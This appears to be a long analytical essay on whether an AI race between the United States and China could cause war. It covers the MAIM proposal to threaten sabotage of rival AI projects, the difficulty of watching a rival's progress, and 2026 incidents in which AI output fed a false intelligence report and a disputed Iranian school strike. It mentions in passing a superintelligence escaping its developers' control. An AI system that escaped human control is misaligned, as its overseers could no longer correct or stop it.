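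The timing of Aschenbrenner's deal creates a similar difficulty. He would offer it as soon as victory was clear, partly to avoid a last-ditch Chinese attempt at sabotage. At that point China could still do serious damage but would expect to lose that ability soon, so the deal would face the commitment problem.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The United States has never had a clearer lead in a major weapon than its monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949.

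The United States gained less from its atomic monopoly than one might expect. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, supported a Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, though they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The monopoly may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the aircraft that supplied the city. It also made it easier for the United States to promise to defend Western Europe after sending most of its army home.

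The United States also tried to use its lead to get a deal. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. America would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons banned first, rejected the plan and went on building its own bomb with the help of secrets stolen from the Manhattan Project.

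This weakens Aschenbrenner's case for a deal led by the stronger side, which he models on nuclear non-proliferation. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons when it helped negotiate the main non-proliferation treaty, which dates from 1968. The nuclear case is therefore better evidence that two well-armed rivals can reach an agreement than that a state with a monopoly can set the terms. Aschenbrenner could reply that the Soviet Union refused American terms in 1946 because it expected to catch up, and that China would have no such hope after an intelligence explosion.

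In the years after 1945, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should use its advantage to demand Soviet participation in an international authority over atomic weapons, and threaten war if Stalin refused. He expected Stalin to give way. But in a 1959 BBC interview, when he was a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament, he accepted that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

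Truman's government never adopted the idea, partly because its atomic monopoly did not give it a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon examined the plan to attack seventy Soviet cities with atomic bombs. It estimated that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning much of Western Europe.

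The government also thought it had time. Weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought a Soviet bomb was most likely to come in mid-1953. Many Americans thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong. NSC-68, the government's main statement of Cold War strategy in 1950, rejected preventive war partly because Americans would find it unacceptable.

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a democracy can hold a frightening lead for four years without attacking, but some of the reasons it held back were practical, and superintelligence might remove them. If a leader could disarm its rival almost without losses, peace would depend much more on the leader's own restraint. The monopoly also provides little evidence about the Manhattan Trap's main prediction, that the side falling behind will attack, because Stalin had no good way to strike American laboratories and factories,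 whereas China can reach American data centres with missiles and cyberattacks.

People who think a large lead would keep the peace can cite the Korean War. North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet atomic test ended the American nuclear monopoly. Historians disagree about how much the Soviet bomb influenced Stalin, because the Communists had also just won the civil war in China, and he had reason to think the United States would not defend South Korea. The United States and the Soviet Union still avoided a direct war for the next four decades, even though neither had a monopoly.

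### Peace through domination

A secure lead could prevent a great-power war because nobody would be able to resist the leader, whatever it demanded. Smaller wars might continue, since weaker opponents sometimes care more about the outcome. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Afghanistan but still withdrew in 2021 with the Taliban back in power.

Aschenbrenner writes that a dictator with superintelligence could have robotic police and soldiers that obey every order and AI that detects disloyalty, and would no longer have to fear a coup or a popular revolt. He wants America to win partly to prevent this. But Katzke and Futerman point out that an American project would give the same power to a company, a project leader or a few officials. Human soldiers can refuse an illegal order, which is one of the last protections against a coup, and an AI army might not refuse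 unless its designers had built it to. A race makes such safeguards harder to design because the work has to be fast and secret.

The leader's aims abroad could also change. Aschenbrenner would promise China non-interference. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) describes an earlier strategy of Amodei's that goes much further. Democracies would first use the benefits of AI to persuade autocracies not to attack them. AI would then help to defeat censorship and improve education, until Chinese people themselves brought about democratic reforms. Many people would welcome that result, but the Communist Party would see the strategy as a plan to remove it from power, even if no American soldiers were involved. The Party would then find it hard to believe a promise of non-interference.

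### Chinese views of an American lead

After Amodei published his September essay, China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang told the state-run *Global Times* that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for cooperation with China while trying to hold it back. Amodei could answer that he needs the lead to slow down safely, but that assumes China should trust the United States with it.

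Amodei also argues that a Chinese lead would allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. A Chinese planner can apply the same reasoning to an American lead. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists already define stability partly by mutual vulnerability. By that definition, AI that threatened China's nuclear deterrent would reduce stability.

Chinese officials can also judge American intentions from government policy, not just from a company's essay. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* attributes the American chip controls of 2023 and January 2025 to the hope that delaying China by a few years would let American companies reach superintelligence first and give the United States a permanent and decisive advantage. The Trump administration repealed the January 2025 rule in May 2025.

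The other experts in the *Global Times* report sound more dismissive than frightened. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, thinks companies exaggerate AI's power so that governments will treat them as "strategic infrastructure" and investors will value them more highly. If China's leaders privately agree, they have little reason to start a war over an American lead. But People's Daily Online, which carried the report, belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper, so its choice of experts is weak evidence of what the leadership believes.

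American officials see signs that the lead is already making China more cooperative. In May 2026, during talks in Beijing about limits on the most powerful models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was interested because the United States was ahead, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). But this is an American account of China's motives. China could also want such talks because it fears losing control of AI or criminals misusing it, reasons that would apply even if the two countries were level.

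## Threats of sabotage as a deterrent

A state that fears a rival's AI could say in advance what would provoke it to attack, in the hope that it never has to. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy around this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, when each side could still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

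### What the proposal says

Under MAIM, the United States and China each threaten to sabotage any AI project of the other's that looks like a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such a project endangers a rival however it turns out, because its owner can either use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else or lose control of it, in which case the AI itself may threaten everyone. A rival would therefore rather wreck the project than wait for it to finish, and if both sides understand this, neither should start one. The same reasoning applies to other powers, and Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage because it has no other way to compete in AI.

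The clearest trigger for sabotage is what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. This activity would drive an intelligence explosion.

The threatened response escalates from espionage to covert sabotage that spoils a training run, then to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which says a standoff of this kind may be the default, also includes attacks on the supply of AI chips. Starting with milder actions gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those actions are enough.

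Hendrycks and his co-authors know that deterrence by sabotage could go badly wrong, so they propose measures to keep it stable. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to each other and discuss their red lines, the thresholds that would trigger a response. Inspections would help them avoid attacking data centres that only run chatbots for consumers. Companies would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and would not fortify them in ways that could alarm a rival.

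In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. A country that deliberately left its most valuable AI facilities open to attack would be doing something similar, strange as that may seem.

### A prediction and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will threaten and sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone plans it, and that the world is already approaching this condition. It also recommends that governments accept the standoff and make it more stable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, criticize the paper for blurring the prediction with the recommendation, and a defender of MAIM who replied under their essay agreed that it could have been clearer. The distinction matters because someone could expect sabotage but want to prevent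 it, or favor a standoff but doubt that governments will create one.

Delaney has estimated how likely the prediction is to come true, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three will happen.

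The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China does this much damage and the United States does not back down, which is high for something that could start a nuclear war. These are one analyst's judgements, and he says that reasonable people can disagree widely about whether the standoff would be better than an American race to superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly escape control unless there is a long pause might accept some risk of war to get that pause.

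### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, in which a state threatens to make its enemy suffer for an attack even if the attack succeeds, from deterrence by denial, in which the state tries to convince the enemy that the attack will fail. Nuclear deterrence works mainly by punishment, while MAIM works mainly by denial because the saboteur threatens to stop a project before it finishes. However, the highest step on MAIM's escalation ladder is punishment.

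In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call this pre-emption, although most strategists would call it prevention. They argue that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. Wildeford and Delaney had listed seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including weapons that survive a first strike and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a saboteur doesn't need to survive an attack before acting, and that the risk of sabotage can discourage a developer even if nobody can prove who was responsible.

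This answers those two points well, but other items on the list also apply to denial. A saboteur still needs to see the dangerous act, know that it has crossed a line, and be confident that the response will work. The other side has to know all this too.

In a nuclear standoff, each side can safely wait because it can still retaliate after the other attacks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that waiting isn't safe in an AI race, because the follower can no longer strike back once the leader has AGI that obeys it, and is ruined along with everyone else if the leader's AI escapes control. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, Mazarr attributes the nuclear peace to neither side being able to get away with striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both being constantly ready to do so.

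If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence, a follower could still retaliate after losing the race, so it would have less need for sabotage. The case for MAIM is therefore strongest if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power.

### Whether a rival would notice in time

MAIM requires each side to know roughly how far the other has progressed. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that either side can. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but a better algorithm or a more efficient way to learn from data can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, although the United States had been following Chinese AI closely for years.

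A state could raise a false alarm about a rival's AI progress or miss a real advance. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. In the opposite case, they miss a new model design and do nothing. A state that wants to avoid sabotage also has a reason to make its AI look less capable than it is. The spying that MAIM requires is hard to distinguish from spying to steal the technology, so it may increase the tension it is supposed to reduce.

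Progress is difficult to measure even with inside access, as the wide range in METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic shows. A foreign intelligence service might steal some of the data METR used, but it couldn't ask Anthropic's staff to explain it.

Suppose a rival needs three months to notice that an intelligence explosion has begun, check the evidence and decide to act. If the explosion takes two months to produce superintelligence, the sabotage comes at least a month too late. The developer can work this out in advance, so the threat does not deter it. If the explosion takes twelve months, the rival has nine months left to carry out the sabotage.

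| Length of the explosion | Time left if the red line is the start of the explosion | Time left if the red line is six months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None (one month too late) | 5 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 15 months |

The time left also affects how violent the response has to be. If the rival needs two months to try each step on the ladder and see whether it worked, nine months is enough for four steps. The rival could begin with covert sabotage and negotiate before doing anything that killed people. With three months it has time for only one step, so it may feel it has to begin with a drastic one.

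Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put superintelligence months to years after full automation, which would give rivals plenty of time. Chan and colleagues calculated a gradual acceleration, which gives this some support. But "months to years" includes the two-month case, in which the threat fails. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if an explosion left too little time, inspections could help states agree on earlier red lines.

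The rival may also take longer than three months to decide. President Kennedy chose to blockade Cuba within a week of seeing photographs of Soviet missiles there in October 1962, but the American debate about attacking China's nuclear programme lasted more than a year. Evidence about AI research is unlikely to be as clear as the photographs from Cuba. A government could decide faster if it prepared its options beforehand, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect intelligence agencies and cyber commands to do this as part of their ordinary work.

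### Where the red line is

A country can approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seems worth a war, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, explains why AI is especially suited to this tactic. AI becomes gradually more helpful to AI researchers, with no sudden jump. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too, so a developer can approach a red line without aiming at it. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training, in ways they do not fully foresee.

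This is already a practical problem. If the AI Futures Project is right that the speed-up is now 1.7, a rival has no obvious reason to act at that level rather than at 1.5 or 2.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM has a red line, namely a huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation on their own. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Laws often rely on vague words like "reasonable" and still restrain people. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot.

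Hendrycks and Khoja think a small early attack can make the line clear if talks fail to do so. The rival learns that it has gone too far while both sides can still stop.

Ambiguity deters in these examples, but both sides would recognise the acts involved. Everyone would know if the American grid had gone down or a Russian jet had crossed a border, and would be unsure only about the response. With AI, the two governments could disagree about whether anything had happened. A company could also keep a few people in its research process and say truthfully that the work was not fully autonomous.

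MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Those are easier to see, and an earlier line leaves more time, as the table shows. But it would delay some of the benefits of AI. Both countries have also already built many such data centres, so a line there would have to limit further construction or require them to give up some of what they have.

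MIRI also finds a circularity in the proposal. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot detect, and it may need inspections to detect it. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and add inspections later. That could work if spies can see enough at the beginning, which Arnold doubts.

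### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Developers watch their training runs closely, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last good copy of the model. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a famous computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A physical attack could do more, but Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

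Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), all at RAND, raise a more basic objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They point out that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about all it would lose if the sabotage happened, so it may as well carry on with the programme.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 5. If sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping the project and does no other harm, going ahead is worth 20 − 5 = 15 on average, while giving up is worth 0. The threat deters this state only if sabotage is more than 95% likely to work. At 80%, the rival has to threaten further damage worth more than 15, perhaps by attacking targets unrelated to AI. MIRI expects MAIM to shift in this way from denial towards punishment, which is usually more dangerous. A cautious government might give up sooner than the calculation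 suggests, to avoid an 80% chance of losing a huge investment.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would work better than the critics expect, at least for now. The largest data centres need so much cooling that they would be hard to put underground, security at most AI companies is very lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also argue that the threat is useful even against a state that is determined to go ahead. That state would have to divert money and effort from research to protection, and it might avoid full automation if it knew that its rivals feared this most.

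The objection that sabotage only delays a project is weak when the saboteur is close behind. If China is six months behind, a six-month delay could let it catch up, and it would no longer have to fear a decisive American advantage. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counts stealing a model as sabotage too, since it narrows the gap without breaking anything. But the United States would probably sabotage Chinese projects in return. Abecassis has seen this happen in several tabletop exercises, where it slowed both sides' progress without stopping it.

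A state that is years behind gains much less from a six-month delay. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country like Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

### Hidden and scattered projects

A state that expected sabotage could spread its AI training over many sites or move it underground. Wildeford and Delaney think advances in distributed computing could make spreading it out practical, and better algorithms don't depend on any particular building. Arnold adds that at least a dozen American companies are developing advanced AI, many of them at several sites, so there is already a lot to monitor.

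Protecting these projects well could make the standoff worse. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if the projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile attacks alone. Without less extreme options, a worried government would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defending a project against every kind of attack would take a lot of time and effort and put its owner at a disadvantage in the race. The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests threatening to attack a large underground data centre before it is finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects AI to help with inspections once development needs fewer chips or fewer large sites. Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and could arrive after the dangerous period has begun. *AI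 Governance to Avoid Extinction* is more hopeful, because governments could deliberately expand what they can see and sabotage.

For the next few years, scattered data centres seem less of a problem for a rival threatening sabotage than secrecy about how they are used. The chips that AI research needs are hard to hide, so the rival may know where every data centre is. But it may not know what the chips are being used for, because a company can move them from serving customers to automated research without changing anything that a satellite could photograph.

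MAIM also conflicts with another part of the same strategy, which is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. That requires good security, while MAIM works better if rival governments can get in. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want the highest level of security, so that states can still monitor each other's projects and launch cyberattacks on them if necessary. In principle, a company could keep out criminals but not the best foreign spies. However, that would be a strange goal to set for its security staff, and a government that stole a model might not keep it safe.

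### The risk of escalation

A saboteur must also consider how a nuclear-armed victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney consider this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

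The RAND critics worry that constant readiness to attack would make each government watch the other's AI with something close to paranoia, and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this could lead to an attack that neither side wanted. Each government thinks the other will attack if it believes its rival is close to superintelligence, so each concludes that it had better attack first, and each knows that the other is reasoning the same way.

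Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics wrongly blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. They argue that states would spy on each other, misjudge each other and consider sabotage even without MAIM. An agreed escalation ladder would at least give states smaller steps to take first and a way to explain their actions. They regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. They also point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded as absurd in 1930 as bombing a data centre may sound now.

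How convincing this argument is depends on what states would do without MAIM. If they were already likely to attack each other's projects, rules and warnings would probably help. But if Burdette and Demelash are right that the risk of preventive war is low, MAIM could commit states, as a matter of policy, to attacks they would otherwise be unlikely to make. Mazarr thinks the danger of a sudden grab for dominance is small, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps and at different times in different fields. The forecasts of late 2026 make his expectation of a long transition seem less reliable, although progress could be both fast and uneven.

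### What governments have done with the idea

Soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, CAIS AF, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's centre, urged the Trump administration to base its AI Action Plan on the paper's three parts: deterrence through MAIM, competitiveness and keeping AI from dangerous groups. The plan that the White House published in July 2025 did not mention MAIM.

In early 2026, Mazarr saw no sign that either Washington or Beijing was thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Mazarr recommended that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, which is the opposite of MAIM. Neither government is publicly known to have adopted or formally rejected MAIM since then.

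Jacob Stokes's proposal to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres uses methods similar to MAIM's, but MAIM would also require the United States to accept the same threat against its own projects.

Iran has come closest to making such a threat in public. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*, WIRED reported in 2026 that Iran had threatened to strike American AI data centres in the Middle East. Iran made the threat because American forces were using AI to choose targets in the war against it, not because it feared superintelligence.

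## How misjudgement or error could start a war

A war could also begin without any government deciding to attack a rival's AI programme. One government might misjudge a rival's strength or willingness to take risks, and push a dispute further than it intended. It might also send soldiers to the wrong ship because of a false report. Governments made such errors long before AI, and have usually caught them in time. Rapid AI progress could make these errors more common and leave governments less time to notice them.

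### Rivals who disagree about who is stronger

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* offers another reason for war besides the commitment problem. Each state knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has an incentive to bluff, so the two may disagree about who would win.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. If both think the first state has a 60% chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.5 to the first and 0.3 to the second. That adds up to 0.8, so they can divide the prize in a way that leaves both better off than a war would. Now suppose the first state thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the second thinks it has a 60% chance. Fighting then seems worth 0.6 to the first and 0.5 to the second. That adds up to 1.1, so no division of the prize can satisfy both.

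Nuclear weapons change this calculation. If each state expected to lose as much in a war as the whole prize was worth, both would do better to settle, even if each were certain it would win. Between nuclear powers, the more dangerous disagreement is about who will back down. If each expects the other to give way first, both may keep raising the risk until an accident or a frightened commander starts the fighting.

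AI gives rival states more reasons to disagree about which of them is stronger. Rendall and colleagues say current assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could study the same models and reach opposite conclusions. They add that a secret cyberattack might already have compromised one side's forces, and that side would then enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it was. The attacker could not easily warn its rival, because proof of the intrusion would show the rival what to repair. Revealing a cyber weapon may therefore make it useless, whereas a state can display its missiles without losing them.

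### What reaches leaders, and how quickly

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five. He was right, and investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds.

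Petrov had minutes to decide, but he knew what the satellites had reported and could judge whether it made sense. AI could help someone in his position by checking other sensors at once. But if it combined many signals into one warning with a high confidence score, it could hide the kind of detail that made him suspicious. Rendall and colleagues worry that AI short of superintelligence may overlook things people grasp intuitively, and that leaders may rely on it too much in a crisis, when AI systems are producing huge amounts of data. Enemies, or third parties who want a war, could also feed it false information.

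Several nuclear powers have promised that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this does not ensure that those people receive accurate information. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in nuclear command systems may give leaders false confidence in their understanding of events. It recommends that governments also examine conventional weapons, sensors and intelligence systems, because these influence nuclear decisions too. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026), Chinese experts have similar concerns, fearing that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and intensify escalation, even as China pursues much the same military technology as the United States.

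### Kreps's case for fast and visible progress

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of Kreps et al. that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, in a "pre-AGI zone" where states know that something transformative is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. Her position is nearly the opposite of the conclusion many people draw from the dangers described above, that AI should advance more slowly. She expects the uncertainty to worsen the security dilemma until striking early seems safer than waiting. She gives the example of 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

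The longer this period lasts, the more chances states have to miscalculate. Kreps therefore prefers to get through it quickly, as long as the main governments and companies can follow each other's progress.

She also expects AGI to help. Before acting, governments could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect other countries. She expects states and companies to build their own simulators and voluntarily adopt common ways of testing them and reporting the results. She considers a single system under the United Nations implausible. Similar forecasts of what would happen could make a settlement easier even if two governments did not trust each other's intentions. In Fearon's example, the two sides' estimates of who would win would move closer together.

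To illustrate her argument with invented numbers, suppose the ambiguous period lasts ten years, with a 0.1% risk of war each month. The risk over the whole period is about 11%. If faster progress shortened the period to one year and left the monthly risk unchanged, the total would fall to about 1%. But if the rush raised the monthly risk to 2%, the total would be about 22%. For her argument to hold, making the period ten times shorter must raise the monthly risk less than tenfold.

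### How much rivals can see

Kreps relies on "moderate" transparency to keep the monthly risk down. She assumes that governments and rival companies can see test results, the scale of training and similar indicators, even if the models and their training data stay secret.

Some of this already exists. Companies publish test results for the models they release, METR publishes time horizons, and large data centres are hard to hide. Kreps also suggests tracking computing power and energy use, and she welcomes the Trump administration's support for models that anyone can download and inspect.

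The most important information is still not public. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is clear only when unreleased models are included, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. A foreign government that followed every public indicator on Kreps's list could have missed that acceleration.

Fast progress also makes the indicators less useful. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a time horizon measured three months ago is too low by a factor of about 1.8. If a government takes another three months to study the result and act on it, the factor is more than 3. If the time horizon doubled only once a year, the same six-month delay would make the measurement too low by a factor of about 1.4. Kreps wants progress to be both fast and visible, but the faster it is, the more often states would have to disclose what they have.

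Kreps recognises that disclosure is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that does not, and she thinks China might see an advantage in secrecy. She proposes small, verifiable steps, since even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake. That is reasonable, but small steps take time, and she assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the ambiguous period may be short whatever governments prefer, and may end before they have agreed on much.

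Her nuclear example is also better evidence for visibility than for speed. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had very few. The photographs corrected a dangerous mistake, and this did not require a faster arms race.

They may also have made the Soviet position worse. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead. A year later the Soviet Union had missiles in Cuba. Historians disagree about how much Nikita Khrushchev wanted to make up for this weakness and how much he wanted to protect Cuba, but the first motive probably mattered. Clear information prevents wars that begin because both sides expect to win. It does much less to restrain a state that correctly sees itself falling behind, and could even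 convince that state to act.

### Whether speed leaves time to correct mistakes

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicts in the same volume that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks this would disrupt economies, domestic politics and international security at once, and that the pace and complexity of the change would make international crises likely.

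President Kennedy took a week to decide on the blockade of Cuba, and a quicker decision might well have been the wrong one. When he first met his advisers, they mostly discussed bombing the missile sites, which would not have given Khrushchev the same chance to withdraw. American officials did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on the battlefield.

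Kreps could reply that AGI would let a government do several days' analysis in an hour, and it might, but Kennedy also had to persuade his generals and allies that week, and Khrushchev needed time to accept that he had miscalculated. Those steps would still take days unless leaders handed more of the decision to machines. The volume's editors add that competitive pressure may make transparency less likely, in which case the world would get the speed Kreps describes without the transparency she relies on as a safeguard. Current evidence points that way, since the companies making the fastest progress are withholding the details.

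### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a mistaken intelligence report. CNN disclosed the incident on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered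 the mistake and called off the operation.

The second use of AI may have been the more harmful. Analysts know that chatbots make things up, so an officer who had seen the original answer might have questioned it. Officers who received a document in the usual format had less reason to doubt it. The mistake was found only because somebody went back to the evidence behind the report, and a faster crisis might not leave time for that.

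This account comes from four anonymous people familiar with the episode who spoke to CNN. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Schuler notes that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer questions either.

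An earlier case suggests this source may have exaggerated. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. Boarding a ship by force during a war would have been more dangerous, especially if the crew had resisted and people had died. Even then, China could have responded in many ways short of attacking American forces.

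The *Yinhe* incident also shows that people can make this kind of mistake without AI. The main difference is speed, since the two governments had weeks to argue about the *Yinhe*, whereas in 2026 the aircraft took off before anyone had properly checked the evidence.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the incident happened under direct human supervision. A person asked the question, read the answer and passed it on. Requiring human approval for every action would not have stopped the report. Checking the report's sources earlier would have stopped it. But according to CNN, American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

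### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing mostly children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

AI's role is disputed. American forces were choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines intelligence and uses AI to suggest targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

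These accounts do not necessarily conflict, because a person can approve a target that a system recommended from bad data. Kalinin's (2026) *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's investigation, lists outdated data among the causes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that blamed a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not exchange information. If that is correct, someone in the American military had recorded that the building was a school, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

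In July, American lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the strike on a school in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them in late October. Until it does, nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether the strike would have happened without AI.

Targeting errors can provoke another country even without AI. In 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The Central Intelligence Agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but its databases still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the attack went ahead. Crowds in China besieged American diplomatic buildings, and many Chinese people still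 believe the bombing was deliberate.

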